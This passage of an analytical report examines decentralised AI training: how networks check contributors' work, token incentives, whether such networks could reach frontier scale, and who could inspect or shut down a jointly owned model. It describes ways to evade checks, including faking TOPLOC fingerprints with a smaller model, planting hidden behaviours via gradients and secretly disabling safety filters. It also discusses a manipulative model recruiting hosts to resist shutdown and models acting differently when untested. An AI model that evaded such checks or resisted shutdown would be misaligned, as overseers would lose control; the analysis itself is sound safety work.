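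A contributor's rating falls only after they send bad updates, and one enormous update could ruin the model before the rating drops. Templar therefore scaled all updates to the same size. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled them relative to the median size. A saboteur could still send an update that earns a good score by lowering the loss on ordinary text while also planting a hidden behaviour.

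Gauntlet suits networks that publish their weights, because the validator needs the whole model to measure its loss. A protocol learning network can't give anyone the whole model, so it would have to measure the loss through the pipeline, using machines that could otherwise be training.

### Verde: finding the first wrong calculation

Verde, from the start-up Gensyn, checks the calculation itself. A customer hires at least two trainers to do the same job and accepts their final results if they match. If they don't, a referee with very little computing power can work out who is wrong. Because the trainers started from the same weights, there must be a first calculation on which they differ, and the referee only has to check that one.

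Suppose the job has 8,000 steps, and both trainers have saved the state of the model at 20 evenly spaced points. They send the referee hashes of these states, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. Both trainers repeat those 400 steps, saving every twentieth state, which narrows it to 20 steps. They then repeat those 20, saving every state, which narrows it to a single step. By this point they have repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job.

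The trainers then send a hash for every operation in the disputed step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where their hashes differ. If both trainers used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee recalculates that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

All of this requires honest trainers' results to match to the last digit. Gensyn wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order, which prevents the chips from using some of their shortcuts. With RepOps, training a version of Llama with about a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and almost five times as long on the much weaker T4. RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues leave models spread over several GPUs to future work.

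Two trainers who each take 67% longer use 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary trainer, so the $20 million run would cost about $67 million. That is far cheaper than cryptographic proofs, but checking a whole run this way is still too expensive, and occasional audits would be more affordable.

Verde needs only one honest trainer to expose a wrong result, whereas a majority vote needs most trainers to be honest. But if one person secretly runs both trainers, both can submit the same wrong answer and no dispute will arise. Verde therefore needs some protection against such Sybil attacks, as Unextractable Protocol Models do.

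### TOPLOC: fingerprints for a model's answers

Hosts can also cheat when they run a finished model. They might substitute a smaller model to save money, or add a hidden instruction telling the model to advertise something. Projects like INTELLECT-2 have a similar problem during training, because strangers produce the attempts that the model learns from.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's method for checking a host's work, which allows for rounding differences instead of removing them. After every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest numbers among the model's final activations, which rounding affects least, along with their positions. The host packs these into a 258-byte fingerprint, whereas the full activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes.

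A checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. The checker then compares its 128 numbers with the host's and rejects the answer if more than 38 differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

In tests, honest hosts with different GPUs and software produced at most 28 such mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, and creating the fingerprint added only 0.26 milliseconds per token.

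A host can still get around the fingerprint check by writing the answer with a smaller model, then running the correct model on that text to get the right fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that slight changes to the weights or the prompt are also hard to detect. Like Gauntlet's validator, the checker needs a complete copy of the model.

### Deposits and spot checks

A network doesn't have to check all the work if it punishes the cheats it catches. Long suggests that contributors put down a deposit, called a stake, before they start. Validators would repeat a small sample of the work, and the network would destroy the stake of anyone whose results differ from theirs by more than rounding can explain.

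If cheating saves c, the penalty is D and the chance of a check is q, then the expected penalty is qD. Cheating doesn't pay when:

qD > c

In the invented example, an hour of GPU time costs $2. If validators check 1% of the hours, the stake has to be more than $200, and repeating that work adds $200,000 to the cost of the run. If they check 10%, a stake of $20 is enough, but the added cost rises to $2 million. The formula assumes that every check of fake work exposes it. If half the fakes pass when checked, the stake has to double.

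A contributor with ten GPUs would need to stake $2,000 under the 1% scheme. Locking it up for the six weeks it takes to contribute 10,000 GPU-hours would cost about $23 in lost interest at 10% a year, so the bigger obstacle for small contributors is having the $2,000 to begin with. If validators checked one hour in a thousand, the stake would be $2,000 per GPU, which is more than many gaming cards cost. The network could hold back a contributor's first earnings instead, but newcomers would then start with no money at stake.

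Stakes don't stop a determined saboteur, who can treat them as the price of the attack. Someone with $100,000 to spend could forfeit 500 stakes of $200 each. An honest contributor who fails a check also loses money.

### One bad stage spoils the rest

Researchers have studied sabotage in data-parallel training for years. The nodes all estimate the same gradient, so the network can compare their estimates and limit the effect of outliers. This is called robust averaging. If five nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −1,000 for one weight, the average is −199.2 but the median is 1.0. More elaborate methods, such as Krum, compare whole gradients. Long cites attacks that made models almost useless despite these methods.

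A pipeline has no such group of estimates to compare at the boundary between stages, because each node works on different text and sends its activations to a single node in the next stage. If those activations are false, every later stage calculates from them, and the gradients that come back are wrong too. The error may grow as it passes through the layers and become noticeable only several stages later, so the network might wrongly identify an honest node as the source. The replicas of a stage can still use robust averaging to combine their gradients, but the honest replicas may already have calculated theirs from false inputs.

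Work on checking pipeline stages is recent. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) redesigned a Bittensor network in which contributors had trained separate models and whoever had the best one received all the rewards. This had led contributors to hoard models. In IOTA, they train one model together, without each having to store all of it. Validators measure each contributor's work, and the network pays tokens in proportion to it.

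Pluralis researchers have published the most detailed tests. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, put trusted verifiers between the stages. In a SWARM network, the trainer programs that already pass data between nodes can do this job. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the activations crossing its boundary:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average of the latest activations

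It keeps a similar average for gradients. It then measures in four ways how far each node's output is from the average, and compares the results with the usual spread. A node is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme deviation, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. When a verifier finds false activations, it notifies the verifiers at all later stages so that they don't attribute the error to the nodes that received them.

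The table shows results for a model with 0.6 billion weights, trained by 128 nodes, where attackers controlled a quarter of the nodes at each stage. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss without checks | Loss with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
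| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with a tenth of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Gradients pointing the opposite way | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The verifiers caught every fake made of zeros or old results, which take little computation and are probably what a dishonest contributor would try first. A node that skipped one of its layers would save less money but might be harder to catch, because its output would change less.

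Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks small enough to escape notice do little damage. The damage is small compared with a loss of 11.76, but a loss of 3.98 still means that perplexity is about 18% higher than it should be, which might be enough for a saboteur.

The verifiers also banned honest nodes. When the attackers used a mixture of methods and controlled three of every eight nodes, about one in six banned nodes was honest. In a test with a 1.2-billion-weight model, most of the nodes banned during one attack were honest. Combining SENTINEL with stakes would therefore be risky for contributors. On the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack.

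SENTINEL relies on honest parties to run the verifiers and the first and last stages. Only honest nodes can take part in the first 1,000 of the 5,000 steps, while the verifiers establish a baseline for normal output. More than half of the nodes at each stage must be honest. The method isn't designed to detect hidden behaviours planted in the model.

This method would also be awkward to use with Unextractable Protocol Models. Each morphing step rotates the activations at a boundary, so the verifier would have to rotate its old average to match. It would need the transform to do that, and a verifier that kept every transform for its boundary could help a thief match stages copied at different times.

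### Paid in tokens

Gauntlet determines how contributors divide a pool of tokens, but not what the tokens are worth. MyToken, a cryptocurrency site, reports in *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* that Templar's own token lost 57.5% of its value when Covenant AI announced its departure in April 2026. A contributor with hourly costs of $2 who had been earning $3 an hour in these tokens would then have earned $1.28 an hour for the same work.

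Token prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI training. Bittensor's main token, TAO, dropped 10.9% in a day in November 2026. *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a wider retreat from cryptocurrency. A fall in price also weakens stakes held in tokens. If a $200 stake loses half its value, the expected penalty in the earlier example drops to $1, making cheating profitable again.

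Bittensor creates new TAO every day and divides it among its subnets, which are separate projects like Templar. It has changed the division rule several times. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* explains that the 64 validators with the most staked TAO originally decided the split, though in practice a much smaller group had most of the influence. The network then began giving more TAO to subnets whose own tokens had a higher price. According to kollab3's *Bittensor Ecosystem Deep Dive*, a team could exploit this by pushing up its token's price, collecting the extra TAO and gradually selling it. In November 2025, Bittensor switched to measuring how much TAO people were moving into each subnet. Learn Bittensor's *Emission* confirms that it went back to prices in June 2026, using a moving average.

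All these rules reward subnets for attracting investors or large token holders, and none bases rewards directly on what users pay. Individual rewards have had a similar problem. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), which analyses nearly two years of data from all active subnets, found that people's earnings depended strongly on how much they had staked and only weakly on how well they performed.

Bittensor's income from users is hard to establish. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) claims that customers paid the network's subnets about $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. Tokenomist, a crypto data firm, says most subnets have no revenue yet. AMBCrypto cites the research firm Pine Analytics, which found no public data on demand.

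AMBCrypto reports that Chutes, the top subnet, receives 14.4% of new TAO, worth $52 million a year. This implies that the network hands out about $360 million a year in total, so even the $172 million is less than half of that.

A new network can use tokens to pay contributors before its model has any customers, whereas Long's scheme asks them to wait until users buy credentials. But a token subsidy doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the model, and Bittensor's is due to shrink. AMBCrypto cites a projection that the rate at which new TAO is issued will halve in late 2026 or 2027. Pine Analytics expects that subnets will then have to charge users roughly twice as much, lose contributors, or depend even more heavily on the subsidy.

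## Whether contributor networks could reach frontier scale

To train a frontier model, a contributor network would need far more computing power than any has had so far, even if it paid its contributors reliably and caught every cheat. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs, which train a model from scratch, had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much.

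### When the lines would cross

Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI says five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Decentralised runs would therefore catch up around the end of 2030 or the middle of 2031.

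The 20-fold rate comes from a very low starting point. Runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which implies that the early ones took around 10¹⁸ FLOP, an amount a single H100 chip can do in less than an hour. Going from one chip to a hundred servers is much easier than going from a hundred servers to a gigawatt of them.

Growth in 2026 seems to have been much slower. At 20-fold a year, the record should have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B, from March, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range for 2025. If frontier runs kept growing 5-fold a year, the largest now use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the gap has widened to about 6,000-fold. Catching up would take more than six years even if decentralised runs returned to their old growth rate.

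Covenant-72B may no longer hold the record, because Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces a later decentralised run with 100 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per weight takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would still leave a roughly 2,500-fold gap. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a much larger model on the subnet that had trained Covenant-72B, but no finished model of that size seems to have followed.

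That subnet's later project, Teutonic, chooses among competing checkpoints. The work behind a losing checkpoint doesn't go into the model, so doubling the number of contributors doesn't double the computing used to train it.

A single donor can currently supply more compute for a training run than any of these networks. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes an open project using GPUs donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. This would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

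### Two ceilings

Epoch AI doubts that contributor networks will reach frontier scale this decade, because they would have to gather an enormous amount of hardware. It uses two earlier projects to estimate how much hardware the networks could attract.

The first, the volunteer project Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a model like GPT-4 or Llama 3. This estimate is generous, because the peak was temporary and Long gives a figure only half as high. Of the more than two million devices that took part, 1.4 million were ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

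The second is Bitcoin, which pays people to run specialised computers. Epoch AI values the equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Such a data centre could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the size of the largest runs as of the end of 2025.

| | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 6 × 10²² |
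| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin, 2026 (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest runs, end of 2025 | about 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest runs, end of 2026 (projected at 5-fold growth) | about 3 × 10²⁷ |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, they would reach even the upper limit in 2.8 years. The gap with the frontier would have shrunk about 50-fold by then, so a network as rich as Bitcoin would still be about 20 times behind.

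A network with many nodes would also use its hardware less efficiently. Epoch AI very roughly extrapolates the penalty measured with up to eight DiLoCo nodes to 10,000 nodes, and estimates that they would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to train an equally good model. At the old growth rates, that would delay catching up by another 1.3 years.

### Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts

Long is more optimistic. In his 2024 paper on the no-off problem, he compared Bitcoin's power use with that of the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to buy. Bitcoin used about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, an average of 17.12 gigawatts, while the H100s would use 0.24 gigawatts at full power. Long concluded that the right incentives can assemble computing power two orders of magnitude greater than the largest centrally controlled pools.

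The actual ratio was 71, but it has since fallen. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre at 946 megawatts in September 2026, and Bitcoin's 2022 consumption was 18 times that.

Comparing electricity is misleading in any case, because mining chips can't train a model. They are built to calculate one kind of hash, which Long notes involves no floating-point operations. He compared electricity for that reason, but a watt of mining equipment is much cheaper than a watt of AI equipment, as the figures behind Epoch AI's $30 billion estimate show. The mining company IREN put the cost of equipment that calculates a quintillion hashes per second at $30 million, including the buildings and electrical equipment. Each quintillion takes 15 megawatts, so the whole Bitcoin network, at 943 quintillion hashes per second, would cost $28 billion and use 14 gigawatts.

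Bitcoin mining hardware costs about $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $30 billion for AI hardware. If miners had spent the same money on AI hardware, they would have about one gigawatt, roughly as much as the largest AI data centre has now, which eliminates Long's factor of 71.

His broader point still holds, because people all over the world did spend billions on Bitcoin mining equipment with no central backer. But much of that equipment belongs to companies like IREN that run it on an industrial scale, rather than to people with a spare computer at home. Miners also receive coins they can sell immediately, which Long's contributors would not.

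### Slow connections are the smaller problem

Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. If INTELLECT-1 had used 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones and sent only a quarter of the changes, its model could have been eight times as large. Because a larger model needs proportionally more text, these savings would allow 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data while training continues could then double the model's size and quadruple the computation.

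Together these steps raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The largest runs of 2025 still used 40 times as much, and INTELLECT-1's nodes had connections of at least 500 Mbps. However, Covenant-72B has used much stronger compression than this estimate assumes, so there is probably room to go further.

Memory use is harder to reduce. Macrocosmos points out that when every participant holds the full model, the smallest participant's memory limits the model's size. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would suit a model with about 2.2 trillion weights, assuming the model used every weight for each token and trained on 20 tokens per weight. At 16 bytes per weight, each participant would need 36 TB of GPU memory, or about 25 servers of the kind Covenant required. Macrocosmos puts the cost of one server at about $50 an hour, so each participant would pay around $1,250 an hour.

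A pipeline avoids this, but it would have to be extremely long. A 24 GB gaming card has room to train about 1.5 billion weights, so the model would need nearly 1,500 stages, compared with seven for Pluralis-8B. Each batch would cross almost 3,000 stage boundaries during its forward and backward passes. At 40 milliseconds per crossing, network delay alone would add up to two minutes. If one node in a thousand failed during that time, about three-quarters of all batches would hit at least one failure. SWARM can send a batch to another replica when this happens, but nobody has tried it on a pipeline nearly this long.

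### Two distant data centres are not a network of strangers

Large companies have begun to train models across several sites, and some people take this as evidence that contributor networks can catch up. Lockwood reports in *multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The two sites had about 3,000 GPUs in total and processed over 96% as much text per second as a single site with the same number.

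In November 2026, the AI company Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion weights at two sites about 9,000 miles apart. The company says the link between them ran at 25 Gbps. Sending an update to every weight, at 32 bits each, would take 41 seconds over that link, compared with 4.7 hours at the home upload speed of 60 Mbps. A signal takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, but this delay matters little when the sites exchange a few large messages instead of many small ones.

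Core Automation's run is good evidence that distance alone doesn't prevent training. It is much weaker evidence about training on thousands of home computers. About 420 home connections have a combined upload speed of 25 Gbps, but in a data-parallel run, each home has to send its own updates, so traffic grows with capacity. Using only two sites also avoids nearly all of the penalty for splitting a run among many nodes. A company that controls both sites knows what hardware it has and when it will be available. It doesn't have to check for fake gradients or worry that one site will steal the model from the other.

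Frontier companies have reason to spread training across several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that splitting a ten-gigawatt run among several sites would make it easier to get enough power without adding much to training time or construction costs. Better methods for training over long distances therefore help frontier companies too, and may let them do even larger runs, which contributor networks would have to match to reach frontier scale.

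### Where the chips would come from

In principle, there are enough chips for contributor networks to reach frontier scale. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, with less than 2% of that total at the largest site. Long adds that data centre owners can join a contributor network, but people with gaming cards can't join a company's private training run.

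But the owners of data-centre chips have other customers. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out GPUs, reported in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero". A network that pays in shares of an unfinished model would have to outbid customers who pay in cash. Gaming cards are more likely to be idle, so it is worth working out how many a frontier run would need.

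The Pluralis-8B run used about 100 nodes at a time, each doing an average of 75 trillion FLOP of useful work per second. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 4.6 million nodes running continuously for 100 days. It would probably need more home computers than that, because Pluralis supplied much of its network's computing power itself. Even during the pandemic, Folding@home had only about 600,000 devices other than CPUs.

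### Could scattered hardware be cheaper?

Advocates argue that contributor networks can compete on price. A July 2026 opinion article in Fair Observer says that decentralised training has been shown to cost less per run than training in a conventional data centre. This could be true for people who already own a GPU and have no better use for it.

Suppose each of the 4.6 million nodes uses 400 watts and its owner pays 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose also that a one-gigawatt data centre can do the same training in 100 days, and its operator pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data centre costs $30 billion and lasts five years.

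| | Home computers | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.84 GW | 1 GW |
| Electricity for 100 days | $750 million | $190 million |
| Hardware and buildings for 100 days | already paid for | $1.64 billion |
| Total | $750 million | $1.83 billion |

The home computers use almost twice as much energy as the data centre and their electricity costs four times as much, but they still cost less overall because their owners bought them for something else. The network could pay each owner about 17 cents an hour and match the data centre's total cost. After spending 7 cents of that on electricity, the owner would keep around $235 for running a gaming card continuously for more than three months. They would also have to put up with the heat and noise, and couldn't use the card for anything else during that time. Some people would accept this, but it would be hard to find 4.6 million of them.

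The advantage disappears if the network needs much more computing than the data centre to train an equally good model. If it needed six times as much, as in the extrapolation to 10,000 DiLoCo nodes, electricity alone would cost $4.5 billion. The advantage also disappears if contributors have to buy or rent their hardware. Covenant's participants needed the same B200 servers that companies use, so their network had no cheap source of chips, and it had the extra costs of slow connections and checking people's work.

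Start-ups have begun offering to rent people's idle gaming PCs to run trained models, though Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* says it is not yet clear that this is profitable. If it is, training networks will have to compete with these start-ups for the same graphics cards.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than pretraining does, because nodes can generate attempts at tasks independently. Generating an attempt involves fewer operations than the backward pass but takes more GPU time, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token and spends most of its time waiting for them. When nodes generate attempts with slightly old weights, the computers updating the model also have to repeat the forward pass with the latest weights.

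If every attempt at a problem gets the same score, the model can't learn which approach was better. INTELLECT-2 discarded these groups of attempts, so it needed even more attempts for each update. Epoch AI sees the extra attempts as a way to move more of the work to distant nodes.

This works well as long as the model fits on each node, as INTELLECT-2's did. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each, so about 60 gaming cards with 24 GB would have to share one copy. BigScience's *Petals*, which runs models on volunteers' machines, generates up to 6 tokens per second for a single user of a 70-billion-weight model. At that speed, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 28 minutes, and one of 100,000 tokens takes more than four and a half hours. The network could run many attempts at once to make better use of the cards, but each would still be slow, and the model might have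 changed too much by the time it finished.

A protocol learning network would face this problem even with a small model, because it can't send its nodes the complete weights. It has to generate every attempt through a pipeline, so it loses much of the advantage that reinforcement learning gives to open projects.

### What has been decentralised so far

In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated control of technology, published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey of the field by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and looked at nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives at every level except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. The Center would have had a strong reason to report a decentralised frontier model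 if one existed.

Vance-Law and Bligen also find that the alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants to run a modest model on its own servers, or for a network that publishes its weights for researchers, but less reassuring for protocol learning, which has to sell access in competition with free open-weight models.

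## Who can inspect, change or switch off a shared model

A company that discovers a serious flaw in its model can take the model offline within hours. In a network with no owner, nobody has that power, and if the weights can't be extracted, outsiders can't examine the complete model either. Long considers the difficulty of stopping a model the greatest long-term risk of protocol learning. He still argues that protocol learning would make powerful AI safer overall than company ownership does. His reasons are that the data and training code would be public, power would be less concentrated, companies would have less reason to race one another, and nobody could download the weights and strip out the safeguards.

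### Public data and code

Making the data and code public would certainly help protect against poisoned models, because anyone could check for tampering, and Long thinks it would eliminate the risk. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training text, and in a public run outsiders can check that they did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which such filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risks. One method took less than 1% of the computing used for training. But filtering seems much less effective at reducing harmful tendencies, such as toxicity. Models can also piece together knowledge from scattered hints in the training text, so reading the data doesn't reveal everything a model has learned.

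A public recipe also doesn't show whether the contributors followed it. A saboteur can send false gradients that plant a hidden behaviour, and checks such as Pluralis's SENTINEL aren't designed to find one. A company training on its own machines faces risks from its employees and its data, but it doesn't accept gradients from strangers. Protocol learning therefore adds this risk, though it makes another kind of poisoning easier to detect.

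### Who gets a say

Long's main worry about concentrated power is that a few companies could shape what people believe. In his example, most schools use AI tutors built on the same few models, so pupils who ask whether oligopolies are bad all get their answer from much the same source. He also worries about smaller countries, which can't afford to train frontier models and have little influence over the ones they use. Under protocol learning, their governments and citizens could contribute some computers and receive part ownership and a say in the design.

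How much influence each contributor has depends on how the network counts votes, which Long doesn't specify. He accepts that contributors with more computing power will have more influence. If votes had been proportional to computing power in the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis would probably have won every vote, since it seems to have supplied more than half of the computing power.

A large contributor can dominate even without a majority. Suppose one company has 40% of the votes and 600 small contributors have 0.1% each. If the company always votes and only a quarter of the others do, it casts 40 of every 55 votes, or 73%. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) lists low turnout, domination by the rich and the exclusion of people who hold no tokens among the known problems of voting by tokens. In protocol learning, most of the model's users would be excluded.

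Giving every contributor one vote would be worse than giving votes in proportion to computing, because one party could pose as hundreds. A popular compromise makes votes proportional to the square root of a person's shares, but it has the same weakness. Someone with 100 shares gets 10 votes under one name, or 100 votes by splitting the shares among 100 names. Votes in proportion to computing at least don't reward fake identities.

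The network could protect small contributors by requiring the owners of three-quarters of all shares to approve any major change. The company with 40% could then no longer push changes through alone, but it could block any it disliked, including shutting the model down.

Long's argument about racing is harder to accept. He expects competition between companies to ease once people see that a network can gather more computing power than any one company, because cooperating would then produce better models. Existing networks are thousands of times too small for that. They also compete with one another, and contributors who earn money from a model have reason to want it finished quickly. A network that approached the frontier might give the companies another rival to stay ahead of.

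### Safeguards that users cannot remove

Long's case is stronger on malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a published model a little further to make it do harmful things. Casper and colleagues report that people have produced thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more laborious.

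If nobody can extract the weights, nobody can remove the model's restrictions without the other owners' agreement. But this does little to prevent misuse while people can download open-weight models that are a few months behind the frontier and probably better than anything a contributor network can train at present.

The network might also weaken this protection to attract customers. Many businesses want a model adapted to their own data, and the network could sell fine-tuning as a service without releasing any weights. Closed AI companies already sell such services, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have used them to get around safeguards.

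Companies usually screen requests and answers with separate programs, called filters, in addition to training the model to refuse. In a pipeline, the hosts of the bottom and top stages would have to run these filters, because only they see the text. A host who secretly switched a filter off could earn more by serving customers whom other hosts turned away. The network would need to check for disabled filters as well as fake work.

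### What an outside evaluator can do

Long and colleagues acknowledge that Unextractable Protocol Models prevent people from inspecting or disabling a model's weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and ways of moderating content. They add that the method could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation.

As a remedy, they propose that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, while the network continuously measures and logs the results so that outsiders can check them. This is reasonable but incomplete, because they don't explain who would choose the group or what it could do if the owners ignored it. Monitoring also covers only the model's behaviour, and safety researchers want to look inside models partly because a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

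Inspection may be slightly less hopeless than Long and colleagues suggest. One common technique is to look for a direction in the activations that indicates some property, such as whether a request is harmful. If the activations are (1, 2) and the direction is (0, 1), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a reading of 2. If a morphing step rotates the activations by 90 degrees to (−2, 1), the same direction gives a reading of 1. To get 2 again, the evaluator would have to rotate the direction to (−1, 0), which requires the secret transform.

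That problem arises at the boundaries between stages. Within a stage, the transform cancels out when the activations are multiplied by the entry matrix, so readings taken just after that point should stay valid. With help from at least one host of every stage, an evaluator could in principle study the whole model this way, though Long and colleagues don't test this. The evaluator would have to take readings without collecting the weights, because a complete set from the same moment would be a stolen copy of the model.

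| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unextractable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test its answers | if the company allows it | yes, in private | yes, by buying access |
| Examine the weights | by arrangement with the company | yes | in pieces, with the hosts' help |
| Fine-tune it to see what the safeguards hide | through the company | yes | if the network allows it |
| Repeat a test years later | if the company keeps the model | yes, on a saved copy | if the network keeps that version |
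| Check the training data and code | rarely | sometimes | yes, if the network publishes them |
| Get a flaw fixed for all users | if the company agrees | no, because old copies remain | if enough owners agree |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with an example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The owners of an unextractable network could replace a faulty version, which is an advantage over open weights, but only if they could agree to do it.

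### The no-off problem

Agreement is hardest to reach on a proposal to shut the model down. The model keeps running as long as enough computers remain online to hold all of it, and no single party can switch them all off. Long calls this the no-off problem.

He is thinking mainly of a model that has become good at influencing people, either because its developers failed to align it with human intentions or because they built it to be manipulative. Such a model could persuade people to add more computers to its network without being conscious or having goals of its own.

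A rough calculation shows how many hosts would have to leave. Take the earlier example of 16 stages with ten replicas of each, and suppose that hosts leave at random and all at once. If q is the share that leaves, then:

chance that the model keeps running = (1 − q¹⁰)¹⁶

If half the hosts leave, the model has a 98% chance of surviving. If 80% leave, the chance drops to 16%, and if 90% leave, to about 0.1%. With some warning, however, the remaining hosts could spread out across the stages, and 16 nodes would be enough to keep the model running slowly, so Long stresses that people would have to withdraw within a short time.

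He also writes that all participants would have to agree, which is too pessimistic because the model stops as soon as any one stage loses all its replicas. Morphing makes this loss hard to repair, because an old backup of the missing stage no longer fits its neighbours. The network could recover only if somebody had backups of every stage from the same moment.

Pluralis could have switched off Pluralis-8B on its own, because it ran every node in the first and last stages. A network could deliberately build in an off switch like this by reserving one stage for a few trustees in different countries. The trustees couldn't run the model without the other hosts, but they could stop it by turning off their machines together. However, the other contributors would have to trust them, and governments would know whom to pressure.

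Without such a switch, shutting down the model depends on people giving up money. A contributor who leaves over a safety concern may lose their income from the model while a newcomer replaces them and the model keeps running. Long points out that potential newcomers would have to turn down the income too.

Long sees one emergency measure for outsiders who consider a training run dangerous. If the network only spot-checks contributors' work, these outsiders could spend a lot of money to derail the run with bad contributions. The better the network gets at verifying work, the less this would help. If verification became efficient and nearly perfect, Long thinks the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communications infrastructure. There is good reason to improve verification, because it protects honest projects from sabotage, but it also makes dangerous projects harder to stop.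 Bad contributions would not affect a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

### Laws that assume somebody is in charge

Governments would prefer to act before a dangerous model exists. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training taking place in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI points out that these proposals assume training over the internet will stay far behind training in data centres. If that changed, regulators would have to track thousands of small sites instead of a few huge ones.

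The assumption looks safe for now because no contributor network is close to the frontier. But Epoch AI notes that decentralised training already limits what rules enforced through large data centres can achieve. Such rules can't be enforced on models small enough for a network to train elsewhere, and those models will become more capable as hardware and training methods improve, even if the networks don't grow.

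Laws also need someone to obey them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It is fairly easy to see which duties a network with no owner could fulfil:

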